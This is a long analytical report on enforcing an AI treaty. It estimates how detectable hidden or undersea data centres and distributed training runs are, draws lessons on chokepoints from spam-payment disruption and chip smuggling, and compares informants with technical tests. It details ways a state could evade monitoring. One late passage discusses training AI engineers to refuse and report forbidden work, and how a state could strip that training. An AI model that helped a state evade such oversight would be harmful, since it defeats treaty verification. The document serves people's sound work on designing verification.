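Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: stopping known chips from being used to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that as the computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips will become impossible first. Monitors can switch off a known chip whatever the size of the forbidden run, and few factories can make new chips, but a smaller hidden site gives off fewer signs that monitors can detect.

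From above, the main sign of a hidden data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, but it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building is unusual.

The table compares this with how long a site would need for a forbidden run. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap training runs, at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The times assume that an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak. At that rate, the earlier example of 2 million chip-hours comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

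| H100-equivalents | Appearance from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | Centuries |

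Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. If a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁷ operations, a state that wants to finish a prohibited run within a year needs a site large enough to detect. If the cap is 10²⁴, a site of about 1 megawatt could finish in a month. As better algorithms force governments to lower the cap, evaders will be able to use smaller sites.

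The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin. It comes from one program that classifies satellite images, which recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed four data centres of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Nobody was trying to hide the test sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than the program, but they can't rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

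Electricity records could help inspectors find large data centres, since an older estimate puts the number above 10 megawatts at only 335 to 1,325 worldwide. Smaller ones would be harder to identify, because an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres exceed 0.1 megawatts and millions of ordinary businesses draw a similar load. The inspected country's utilities would also have to cooperate, and a state could keep a data centre out of their records by generating its own power.

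### Under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a more exotic way to evade monitoring, which is to build a training site of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The site would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and fill 75 to 100 sealed pods, each drawing more power than any underwater pod independently verified to have operated. Seawater would cool the site, and existing submarine cables can carry far more power than it would need.

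Repairs are the main obstacle to training large models in undersea pods. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. To fix many faults, somebody has to clean or replug a cable, which in current designs means raising the whole pod. A state could install spare chips and connections instead, but that would be expensive and cause long delays. Servers in Microsoft's undersea test pod failed at an eighth of the usual rate on land, but the pod held no AI chips, and Teague and colleagues don't expect sealed pods to prevent the optical faults that trouble large clusters.

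The undersea site would be hard to find once it was running. Ocean currents would disperse its heat, and a listening device would have to come within about 5 to 20 kilometres, probably inside the state's territorial waters. Construction would be much easier to detect. Building the pods takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which fewer than 20 countries can do, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cable. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships. The satellites would miss a cable that the state laid before the treaty or disguised as commercial work, although later repair visits might reveal the site.

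Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose an old mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians can walk in and trucks attract no attention. They didn't examine those alternatives in the same depth, so the ranking is a judgement. Still, a state can pick the easiest way to evade monitoring, so the difficulty of any one way is little reassurance.

### One training run over many sites

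A state could also split a training run among sites that are each too small to notice. Scher and Thiergart assumed that such sites could work together when they warned about sites of 5,000 chips. This is easier with the training methods mentioned earlier, in which groups of chips share results only occasionally, so the sites don't need very fast links.

Two public projects show how far this has come. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100 chips spread over several continents. In March 2026 a project called Templar reported Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained over the ordinary internet. A common approximation for the computing in such a run is

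operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. INTELLECT-1 used about a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10²². Covenant-72B used about 1.1 trillion, which gives 4.8 × 10²³. So the public record grew about eightfold in 16 months and reached half of the lowest proposed ceiling. It was still about 2,000 times below the highest. A state with private fibre links between its sites should do better than volunteers, but nobody has publicly shown that the method works at 10²⁷.

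Splitting a run also multiplies the chances of discovery. Suppose a state spreads 100,000 chips over 20 sites and inspectors have an independent 5% chance of finding each. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Each site needs power, guards and technicians, and an intelligence agency might intercept the data that passes between sites. But the state can encrypt that data. And if it hides all 20 sites in the same way, the chances of finding each one are not independent, so inspectors might miss them all.

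### What guarding declared sites is still worth

A card thief could move online in an afternoon, and any number of others could follow. But a state that decides to cheat after signing a treaty needs a building, power, staff and chips. A data centre usually takes a year or more to build, which gives inspectors time to notice. If inspectors also control the supply of new chips, the state can't equip its hidden sites with more chips than it had concealed when it signed.

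The number of chips a state can hide limits the harm that displacement can do. Suppose a state has a million chips at declared sites and another 20,000 hidden, and inspectors can reliably prevent cheating at the declared sites (an earlier section covers sensors there). The state can then use about 2% of its chips for forbidden work. If the ceiling is 10²⁷ operations, the hidden chips need about four years to reach it, so guarding the declared sites keeps most of its value. If the ceiling is 10²⁴, they need less than two days, and guarding the declared sites is of little use.

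Delay also protects less against a state that built a hidden site before it signed. That state has already done the work of moving, and monitoring the declared sites doesn't slow the hidden one. A search for hidden sites in the treaty's first months would be more useful than the same search later, because it would target the one stock of chips that guards and supply controls can't reach.

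## Cutting off suppliers and payments instead of detecting messages

A scammer who switches from email to text messages still has to collect the victim's money. Defenders can therefore target the suppliers that evaders depend on, including those that handle payments, whatever channel the evaders use. Such efforts may explain part of the fall in spam's share of email since 2009. Filters keep messages out of the inbox, but they reduce sending only indirectly, by making spam less profitable.

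### What a spammer has to buy

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced one spam advertisement from the email to the delivery of the product. In October 2010 a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, sent out an email offering Viagra. The link used a domain name bought from a Russian registrar nine days earlier. The website ran on a machine in Brazil and the payment page on one in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the card payment, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

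The spammer probably handled little of this. Most spammers worked on commission, typically 30% to 50% of each sale, for an online store that supplied the website and arranged payment and delivery. Both the store and the spammer relied on outside firms, any of which could refuse to serve them.

### McColo and Rustock

McColo, a Californian hosting company, hosted the controllers of six large botnets (Clayton 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). Complaints about it had achieved nothing. On 11 November 2008, the two firms that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after the Washington Post showed them evidence. The infected computers in the botnets stopped sending spam because they no longer received instructions.

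Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* reported that attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60%. Other organisations reported falls of between 5% and 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of suspect addresses for mail providers to block, thought the low figures came from providers who counted only the spam that got past such lists. Clayton's data from a British internet provider fit this explanation. After the shutdown, blocking by address caught a much smaller share of spam, and rejections of mail to non-existent addresses fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000. Much of the spam that disappeared had been easy to block, so users with good filters would have noticed a smaller change than 60%.

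The effect was temporary. McColo got back online for a few hours on 15 November, and its botnets immediately resumed sending spam. By the end of the month two large botnets, Rustock and Srizbi, had revived (Virus Bulletin, *Spam levels bounce back*, 2008). The security firm MessageLabs dated the full recovery to February (eWeek), while Google dated it to the second half of March. Google's researchers also suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets and running some below capacity to avoid attention (Martin, *Spam levels recover*, 2009).

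Spamhaus pointed out that the shutdown had probably also disrupted police investigations of McColo's customers. Treaty inspectors who cut off a suspicious chip dealer could likewise lose the chance to learn where its earlier shipments went.

Rustock lasted until March 2011, when Microsoft obtained a US court order and seized the botnet's control servers from hosting companies in seven American cities. Microsoft also worked to stop the operators from registering the backup domains that infected computers would check for new instructions. Symantec measured a drop of about a third in worldwide spam within two days. By June, Microsoft counted fewer than half as many infected computers as before, and the botnet never recovered.

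Microsoft's success against Rustock suggests that removing a supplier works better when the defender also blocks the replacement. But this comparison covers only two cases, and Rustock's operators may also have had less reason to rebuild, because selling pills by spam became harder later that year.

### Buying from spammers to find their banks

To find out which suppliers mattered most, Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010. They compared the pages of sites selling medicines, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software, and grouped the sites into 45 sales programmes. They then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 went through to final payment. The card issuer's records showed the seller's bank, which the websites didn't reveal.

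The 76 payments went through 13 banks. Three of these, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served the programmes advertised in more than 95% of the spam for the three kinds of goods that Levchenko and colleagues studied. The figure doesn't measure sales. Only about 38% of the links led to such goods, and the researchers left out pornography and gambling. They also assumed that all the sites in a programme used the same bank. Their repeat purchases supported this, with two exceptions.

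Domain registration was concentrated too, with one Russian registrar handling almost 40% of the domains. But spammers could easily go elsewhere. Levchenko and colleagues reasoned that the damage from losing a supplier is

damage = cost of a replacement + income lost while finding one

A new domain cost as little as $1 and took minutes to arrange. A thousand infected computers cost about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia. Replacing a card-payment account took at least five days, and the old bank might keep money it had withheld to cover refunds, commonly 10% of revenue for three to six months. A store that took $100,000 a month could lose $60,000 in six months of withheld money and roughly another $50,000 in two weeks without sales.

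Orders placed over the next four months revealed only one new bank, which supports the idea that few banks were willing to process spammers' payments. But Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing those banks might not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

### When the card networks acted

In June 2011 Visa raised its fines and classed online pharmacies as high-risk customers. Banks signing up new high-risk online sellers had to hold $100 million in equity. Around the same time, the owners of counterfeited brands gained a quicker way to complain. They could place a test order and report the site, and the card network would then identify the seller's bank and demand action.

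*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), by several of the same researchers, measured the results. The researchers placed 676 orders with 40 programmes over two years and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days of the complaint. The table shows what happened to the researchers' next purchases from the same programme.

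| Seller and whether anyone had complained | Accounts that went out of use | Next payment used the same bank | Next payment used another bank | No further order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacy, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints were clearly associated with sellers changing banks, which took time and cost them money. Pharmacies were no more likely to stop selling after complaints. Software sellers were, but that result is based on six accounts out of 16. Brand owners also chose which sellers to pursue, so the accounts with and without complaints may have differed in other ways.

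The better evidence on software comes from the sellers. One large software company complained about every programme selling counterfeit software, and then about each new account the programmes opened. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade, and a week later wrote that all the programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues thought the pharmacies survived because the complaints against them were less thorough and their business was larger and more profitable.

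The surviving sellers adapted. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents or a prescription, which screened out test buyers but also drove away customers. A marketer for one pharmacy programme complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Two software programmes stopped selling the products of the company that was filing complaints but kept selling other brands, because only a brand's owner could file a complaint about sales of that brand.

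Sellers also hid what they sold. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for the type of business. By the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a wrong one, such as the code for a grocery shop. One programme that sold software ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. These arrangements were fragile because many banks closed such accounts as soon as they discovered them.

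Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that payment pressure also limited services that knock websites offline for a fee. But this pressure works only while criminals need the payment system. Counterfeit-software sellers had little success with Bitcoin in 2012, whereas ransomware gangs have since collected large sums in cryptocurrency without a bank to process card payments.

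### Making senders identify themselves

Mail providers can also make it harder for senders to replace a blocked identity. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to prove that they control the domain shown as the sender. They do this by publishing a list of the servers that may send their mail and adding a cryptographic signature to each message. They must also offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed in 2025.

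Google said that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. That measures senders' compliance rather than the amount of spam stopped, because a spammer can buy a domain for a dollar and authenticate it properly. But a new domain has no record of sending legitimate mail, and once the provider blocks it, the spammer has to start again with another. There doesn't seem to be an independent estimate of how much spam the rules prevented.

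Google had already tried to raise spammers' costs by studying how criminals registered accounts in bulk, which Google (2015) said made fake Google accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market. An increase of that size matters to a spammer who needs thousands of accounts, but hardly to someone who needs only one. A state that wants a single forbidden AI model would similarly be willing to pay well above the market price for the chips.

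### Three conditions for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a good or service that many evaders depend on and few firms provide. The spam cases suggest that replacing a provider must also be slow, as it was with bank accounts. One registrar handled almost 40% of the domains, yet spammers could replace it within minutes. The provider also needs something to lose. McColo had ignored complaints, but the two firms that connected it to the internet had reputations to protect, and a bank that defied Visa risked fines and eventually expulsion from the card network.

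| What the evader needs | Who provides it | Time to replace | What the provider could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected computers | Many criminals | Short | Little |
| Domain names | About 900 registrars in 2011 | Minutes | Its accreditation, though this is rare |
| Botnet controllers | Thousands of hosting firms | Weeks to months after McColo | Its internet connection |
| Card payments | A few willing banks | Days to weeks | Visa membership, fines |
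| Advanced AI chips | Very few firms at several stages of production | Years, for a new factory | Export licences, other customers |

### Counting AI chips

By these criteria, new AI chips look like a better chokepoint than banks. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. All of these firms have many lawful customers and would lose a lot if governments stopped them from exporting. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory couldn't currently make frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex to hide.

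If few firms make the chips, inspectors can count them. An upper limit on the number of hidden chips is

hidden chips ≤ chips made − chips traced

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

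A million chips that each performed like an Nvidia H100 could together reach 10²⁷ operations, the highest training ceiling proposed for a treaty, in about a month. A single state is unlikely to own all of them, but a tenth of them could reach that ceiling in ten months.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't tell inspectors where they are. Epoch AI had identified buildings housing only 15% of them, about 3 million, although it was looking only for large sites. Even with good records, a 2% error in the production count would be about 400,000 chips, enough to fill four sites of 100,000. A treaty body could do better than outside researchers if the factories gave it serial numbers and it checked each delivery.

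Scher and Thiergart describe a way to follow chips after delivery. A chip could sign a reply to a trusted server, which would measure how long the reply took. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most about 1,000 kilometres away:

200 km/ms × 10 ms / 2 = 1,000 km

The division by two accounts for the round trip. A slow reply proves nothing, since the connection may be poor. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could move the chip and answer from another machine, so the method needs better protection against tampering than current chips probably have.

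### Smuggled chips and front companies

US export controls show how well chip makers can keep their products from a determined buyer. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers had to infer the number from press reports, online sales and similar traces.

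Court cases confirm that the trade exists but give little evidence of its size. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At around $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, about as many as the small sites that worry Scher and Thiergart would hold. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors alleged that servers worth at least $510 million reached China within a few weeks in 2025.

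Front companies have deceived the supplier at the chokepoint. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that firms acting for the Chinese company Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC. Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. TSMC had a great deal to lose, but it couldn't refuse an order from Huawei while it believed the order came from someone else. The banks had the same problem with pharmacies that posed as grocery shops.

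Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to smuggling under a treaty. Today a Chinese buyer breaks no Chinese law by importing a restricted chip, and Beijing has no duty to stop the import. If China signed a treaty, its customs officers and police would be expected to help enforce it, although they would be unreliable if the government itself was cheating.

### Factories and chips the state already has

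China could reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers by making its own chips. Huawei's recent AI processors come largely from SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, which works without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Press reports that autumn put Huawei's 2026 target for its 910C chip alone at about 600,000. A small part of such production would be enough to fill a hidden site, although Huawei may miss that target and each of these chips is weaker than Nvidia's best.

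A treaty can't cut an evader off from a factory the evader controls, just as Visa couldn't have threatened a bank that the spammers owned and that didn't need Visa. Inspectors would have to work inside Chinese factories, and China would want the same access to the suppliers of American companies. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track, but they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The firms that dominate production are in the United States or in places friendly to it, so cutting off supplies from them would hurt China far more than America, and Beijing might see such a treaty as export controls under another name.

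Chips already in use are a harder problem. The pill sellers needed their bank for every sale, so losing it stopped their income at once, but a state needs TSMC only until the chips are delivered, and they can then run for years.

Better algorithms would also make a hidden stock of chips more useful. In the earlier example, 20,000 hidden chips needed about four years for a forbidden run at the 10²⁷ ceiling. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model halved every year, the same chips could train one in about six months by the third year after signing, with no new chips added.

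## Informants and investigators compared with technical tests

Counting new chips won't reveal chips that a state hid before it signed a treaty, but the people who installed, powered or guarded them might. In several older contests, informants exposed major cases that tests had missed for years. Technical evidence often became useful only afterwards, as proof, so exposing a violation and proving it should be considered separately.

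### Lance Armstrong

The American cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France every year from 1999 to 2005. In 2012 the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) banned him for life and published its evidence in its *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility*. His lawyers had claimed that he passed 500 to 600 tests. USADA had tested him fewer than 60 times, and the International Cycling Union (UCI) reported about 215 samples, some of which were used only to measure blood values.

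The team's riders got past these tests by avoiding testers, keeping doses low and using methods that no test could detect. Staff also often seemed to know when testers were coming. Most of Armstrong's rivals probably doped too. Of the 21 top-three finishers from 1999 to 2005, USADA linked 20 to likely doping through confessions, sanctions, public investigations or blood values above the UCI's limit.

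In April 2010, USADA learned about doping on Lance Armstrong's cycling team from informants rather than from a positive test. The first was Paul Scott, who knew what Armstrong's former teammate Floyd Landis had seen, and the second was Landis himself. Journalists and former associates had raised suspicions for years, and Armstrong had attacked many of them in public. But now USADA had an insider willing to help, and it could approach the other riders.

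According to USADA's *U.S. Postal Service Pro Cycling Team Investigation*, 26 people testified under oath, 15 of them riders. Bank records showed that Armstrong had paid more than $1 million to a Swiss company controlled by the doctor Michele Ferrari. Emails showed that Armstrong was in contact with Ferrari and his son while he claimed to have no professional relationship with the doctor.

The laboratory evidence came last. The physiologist Christopher Gore examined Armstrong's blood results from the 2009 and 2010 Tours and estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that seven low reticulocyte readings had occurred naturally. Those readings were on file before USADA charged Armstrong, but nobody had brought a case based on them. USADA wrote that it would have gone to a hearing confidently even without any samples.

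The witnesses had something to gain, because the rules allowed USADA to cut a ban by up to three quarters for substantial help. Six active riders accepted six-month bans instead of the usual two years. But they also confessed to their own doping and lost results, and five witnesses gave up the chance to ride at the 2012 Olympics. Armstrong declined a hearing, so nobody cross-examined the witnesses. In January 2013 he admitted on television that he had doped in all seven of his Tour victories, but he denied doping in 2009 and 2010. The blood readings therefore matter most for the years he still disputes.

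### Operation Aderlass and WADA's figures

In January 2019 the Austrian skier Johannes Dürr, who had failed an EPO test at the 2014 Winter Olympics, described his doping in a German television documentary. Prosecutors in Munich then questioned him. Six weeks after the broadcast, in Operation Aderlass ("bloodletting"), police raided the Nordic skiing world championships in Austria and premises in Erfurt, Germany. They caught one skier with a transfusion needle in his arm. Investigators linked more than 20 athletes to Mark Schmidt, an Erfurt doctor who had run a doping ring for about seven years without any test exposing it. A Munich court sentenced him to almost five years in prison in 2021.

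Such cases are memorable, but most recorded violations still come from positive samples. Of the 1,804 violations WADA counted in 2017, 345 (19%) came from other evidence. These figures are too old to show the current balance. The 19% overstates informants' contribution because it includes athletes who refused or evaded a test. But it also leaves out some of their work, because a tip can lead testers to an athlete whose violation WADA then counts as a positive sample. The syringe of THG that a coach sent to USADA likewise led to positive samples. Informants also exposed Russia's state-run doping, which a later section covers.

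### Who reveals fraud in companies

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects cases in which people cheat the organisations they work for. In its report *Occupational Fraud 2026*, tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and outside auditors only 2% to 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers most of the rest.

Tips were also slow. The typical fraud exposed by a tip had lasted 12 months, compared with six months for those found by surveillance or monitoring. Organisations with a formal channel for reports caught fraud after a median of 11 months, and those without one after 17. Organisations that set up such channels may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. Most of the data concern theft and bribery rather than the accounting fraud that outside auditors look for. Only about 6% of the cases involved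 false financial statements, and those frauds typically lasted two years.

The sample consists of cases that ACFE members had investigated, as CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* notes. It leaves out undiscovered schemes, so the 43% is a share of exposed frauds, not of all frauds. Dyck and colleagues estimated that only a third of frauds at large American companies come to light. If that holds more generally, and tips expose 43% of that third, then tips expose about 14 of every 100 frauds.

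Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied the informants themselves in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases that somebody other than the company's management revealed, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the US markets regulator, the SEC, 7%. Journalists and industry regulators exposed many of the others. (A later section describes how informants and journalists exposed the German payments company Wirecard.)

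Money seemed to make employees more willing to speak. American law lets people who report fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Health-care companies do much of their business with the government, and employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. Health-care fraud may also be easier for ordinary staff to notice, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing significant responsibilities as a result of speaking.

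### Three secret weapons programmes

Insiders and exiles have also exposed governments that broke arms-control promises. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. Those agencies may know of a violation long before the public does, which makes it hard to say who found it first.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, then built a vast secret programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme had been running under the treaty for about 15 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. American officials had suspected a violation since at least 1980, after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists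 found this plausible. Pasechnik gave Western governments a far clearer idea of the programme's scale. American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, but their hosts had cleaned up the sites and denied everything. A second senior defector and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, provided the strongest confirmation in 1992.

Inspectors had exposed Iraq's production of biological agents before the famous defector arrived. For four years after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told United Nations inspectors that it had never produced biological weapons. The inspectors traced its imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria and found that it couldn't account for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, though it denied putting them into weapons.

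Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan five weeks later. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads, and led inspectors to a farm where it had stored hundreds of thousands of pages of records. In 2002 US Vice President Dick Cheney cited Kamel as evidence that defectors often revealed more than inspections did. But Iraq had made its first admission before Kamel fled, because of the nutrient accounts. Cheney didn't mention that Kamel had also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. Kamel returned to Iraq in 1996, and gunmen acting for the regime killed him within days.

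In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. By then Iran had been working on uranium enrichment for about 17 years, although construction at Natanz was much more recent. American officials later said they had already been watching Natanz, and some analysts suspect that Israeli intelligence gave the group its information. If so, the exiles publicised a discovery that others had made.

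Iran argued that it didn't yet have to declare an unfinished plant. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and later took swabs, which picked up particles of highly enriched uranium. The inspectors also found enriched particles at a Tehran workshop that Iran had refurbished before letting them take samples. Iran said the particles came from imported equipment, and the IAEA later found evidence that supported much of this explanation. The swabs still helped prove that Iran had hidden nuclear work, which the exiles' claims couldn't have done.

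These programmes ran for 10 to 17 years before the disclosures, counting Iraq's from the mid-1980s. This range also excludes programmes that nobody has exposed, so the average for all secret programmes may be longer.

### How many people a secret AI programme needs

Developers' published credits give a rough idea of how many people build a leading AI model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding staff at its partner Microsoft), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who would know about a hidden data centre, such as builders, guards, technicians and suppliers. A state that ran a forbidden job at a declared site would need fewer of these people, but it might need specialists to fool the sensors.

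If *N* people know the secret for *t* years, and each has an independent chance *q* of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*N* × *t*)

The chance that any one insider discloses the secret in a given year, *q*, is hard to estimate. Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 people, according to its former deputy head. If Pasechnik was the first to reveal it after 15 years, that is one disclosure in 450,000 person-years. For a cycling team, suppose that 50 people knew about the doping for 12 years before one of them went to the authorities, or one disclosure in 600 person-years. A secret AI programme with 1,000 people would have a 0.4% chance of exposure in two years at Biopreparat's rate and a 96% chance at the cycling team's rate.

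Both rates are crude, but the gap between them shows why the number of accomplices alone is a poor guide to how soon a secret will leak. Many Biopreparat workers knew only their own part of the work, and Soviet citizens couldn't easily travel or speak to foreigners. ACFE's data also give little support to the idea that larger groups leak sooner, since frauds with one, two, or three or more perpetrators all lasted a median of 12 months. Rank made a bigger difference. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months, and those by owners and executives, who presumably have more power to keep subordinates quiet, lasted 23.

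Limiting each worker's knowledge to one part of a project reduces the number of people who understand its purpose. A state could tell technicians in an AI programme, for example, that a hidden data centre ran weather forecasts for the army. Such secrecy doesn't necessarily stop a rival's spies. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people. Most didn't know its purpose, but the Soviet Union recruited scientists who did.

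### What the proposals offer informants

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors let employees compare the state's declarations with what they have seen at work, so that even partial knowledge would be useful. A technician might not know that a training job was forbidden, but could notice that the register listed 8,000 chips in a hall that held 10,000. The state's representative could supervise the session to stop commercial secrets from leaking, but wouldn't see the employee's screen.

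Informants also need a safe way to get a message out, because a government can watch its citizens' homes and computers. Under the same proposal, the state would regularly send relevant employees to an office the inspectors controlled. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could identify an informant from the length of a conversation. The state might send only loyal employees or impostors, but inspectors could compare names with published research and test whether visitors had the knowledge their jobs required.

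Scher and Thiergart recommend asylum for informants, reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews at neutral sites with guarantees of privacy and safety. They think governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in less than a year. Asylum works best for people who can leave with their families. Kamel's death shows that an informant who goes home has little protection.

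Baker and colleagues point to the SEC's rewards for informants, which totaled about $600 million in 2023. Each award is 10% to 30% of the fines that the tip helps to secure. A state that broke an AI treaty might never pay a fine, so other governments would probably have to fund the rewards. Large rewards could also attract false accusations, and Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms a claim.

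It is unclear whether any of this would work against a determined government. The health-care figures come from a country where informants can sue their employers and courts enforce the awards. An engineer in a secret state project would risk prison or worse by informing, and may also believe the project protects the country.

### When AI systems do the work

If AI systems write the code and run the experiments, fewer engineers will need to know about a forbidden project. Suppose a project has 500 model developers, who are the people best able to recognise a violation, and 300 people who build, guard and maintain the site. If AI systems replace 90% of the developers, the staff falls from 800 to 350, and most of those who remain may know only that they are looking after computers.

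Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including leaders, maintenance staff and anyone required to oversee the AI systems. They also suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse forbidden work and try to report it. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar agreement, under which AI systems would refuse to help violate treaties. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

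A state could remove the training or build a model without it. Baker and colleagues reply that this would still involve people who might talk. But the group could be very small, and once it had a compliant model, it could make copies without recruiting anyone else. An automated engineer would also need a way to contact inspectors from a state-controlled network.

### How tests and informants help each other

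Landis and Dürr had both failed drug tests years before they spoke, Landis after the 2006 Tour. Failing the tests hadn't exposed the doctors and teammates who helped them dope, but it had taken away both men's standing in the sport, which may have made them more willing to talk. Similarly, if inspectors caught a site manager falsifying a register, an AI treaty could offer the manager immunity for saying who had ordered it.

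Tests can also force an evader to involve more people. Baker and colleagues point out that a state trying to defeat chip monitoring might need engineers to find weaknesses in the hardware and workers to tamper with it. An expert they interviewed estimated that the United States had only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Inspectors might be able to identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report it if their government approaches them.

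Informants, in turn, tell inspectors where to use their most intrusive tests. Suppose one of 501 sites is cheating, and an engineer accuses a particular site. If an accusation is 20 times as likely against a guilty site as against an innocent one, it raises the chance of guilt from 0.2% to about 4%, the same as a single power alarm did in the earlier example. If inspectors then re-run that site's jobs and the re-run also flags it, the chance rises to about 76%, as in that example.

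Inspectors need physical checks because informants can lie. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the US government used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion. UN inspectors visited the site he had described a few weeks before the war. They found a wall where he said vehicles drove in, and their samples contained no trace of biological weapons. The invasion went ahead, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made the story up.

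## Auditors who accepted false proof of declared assets

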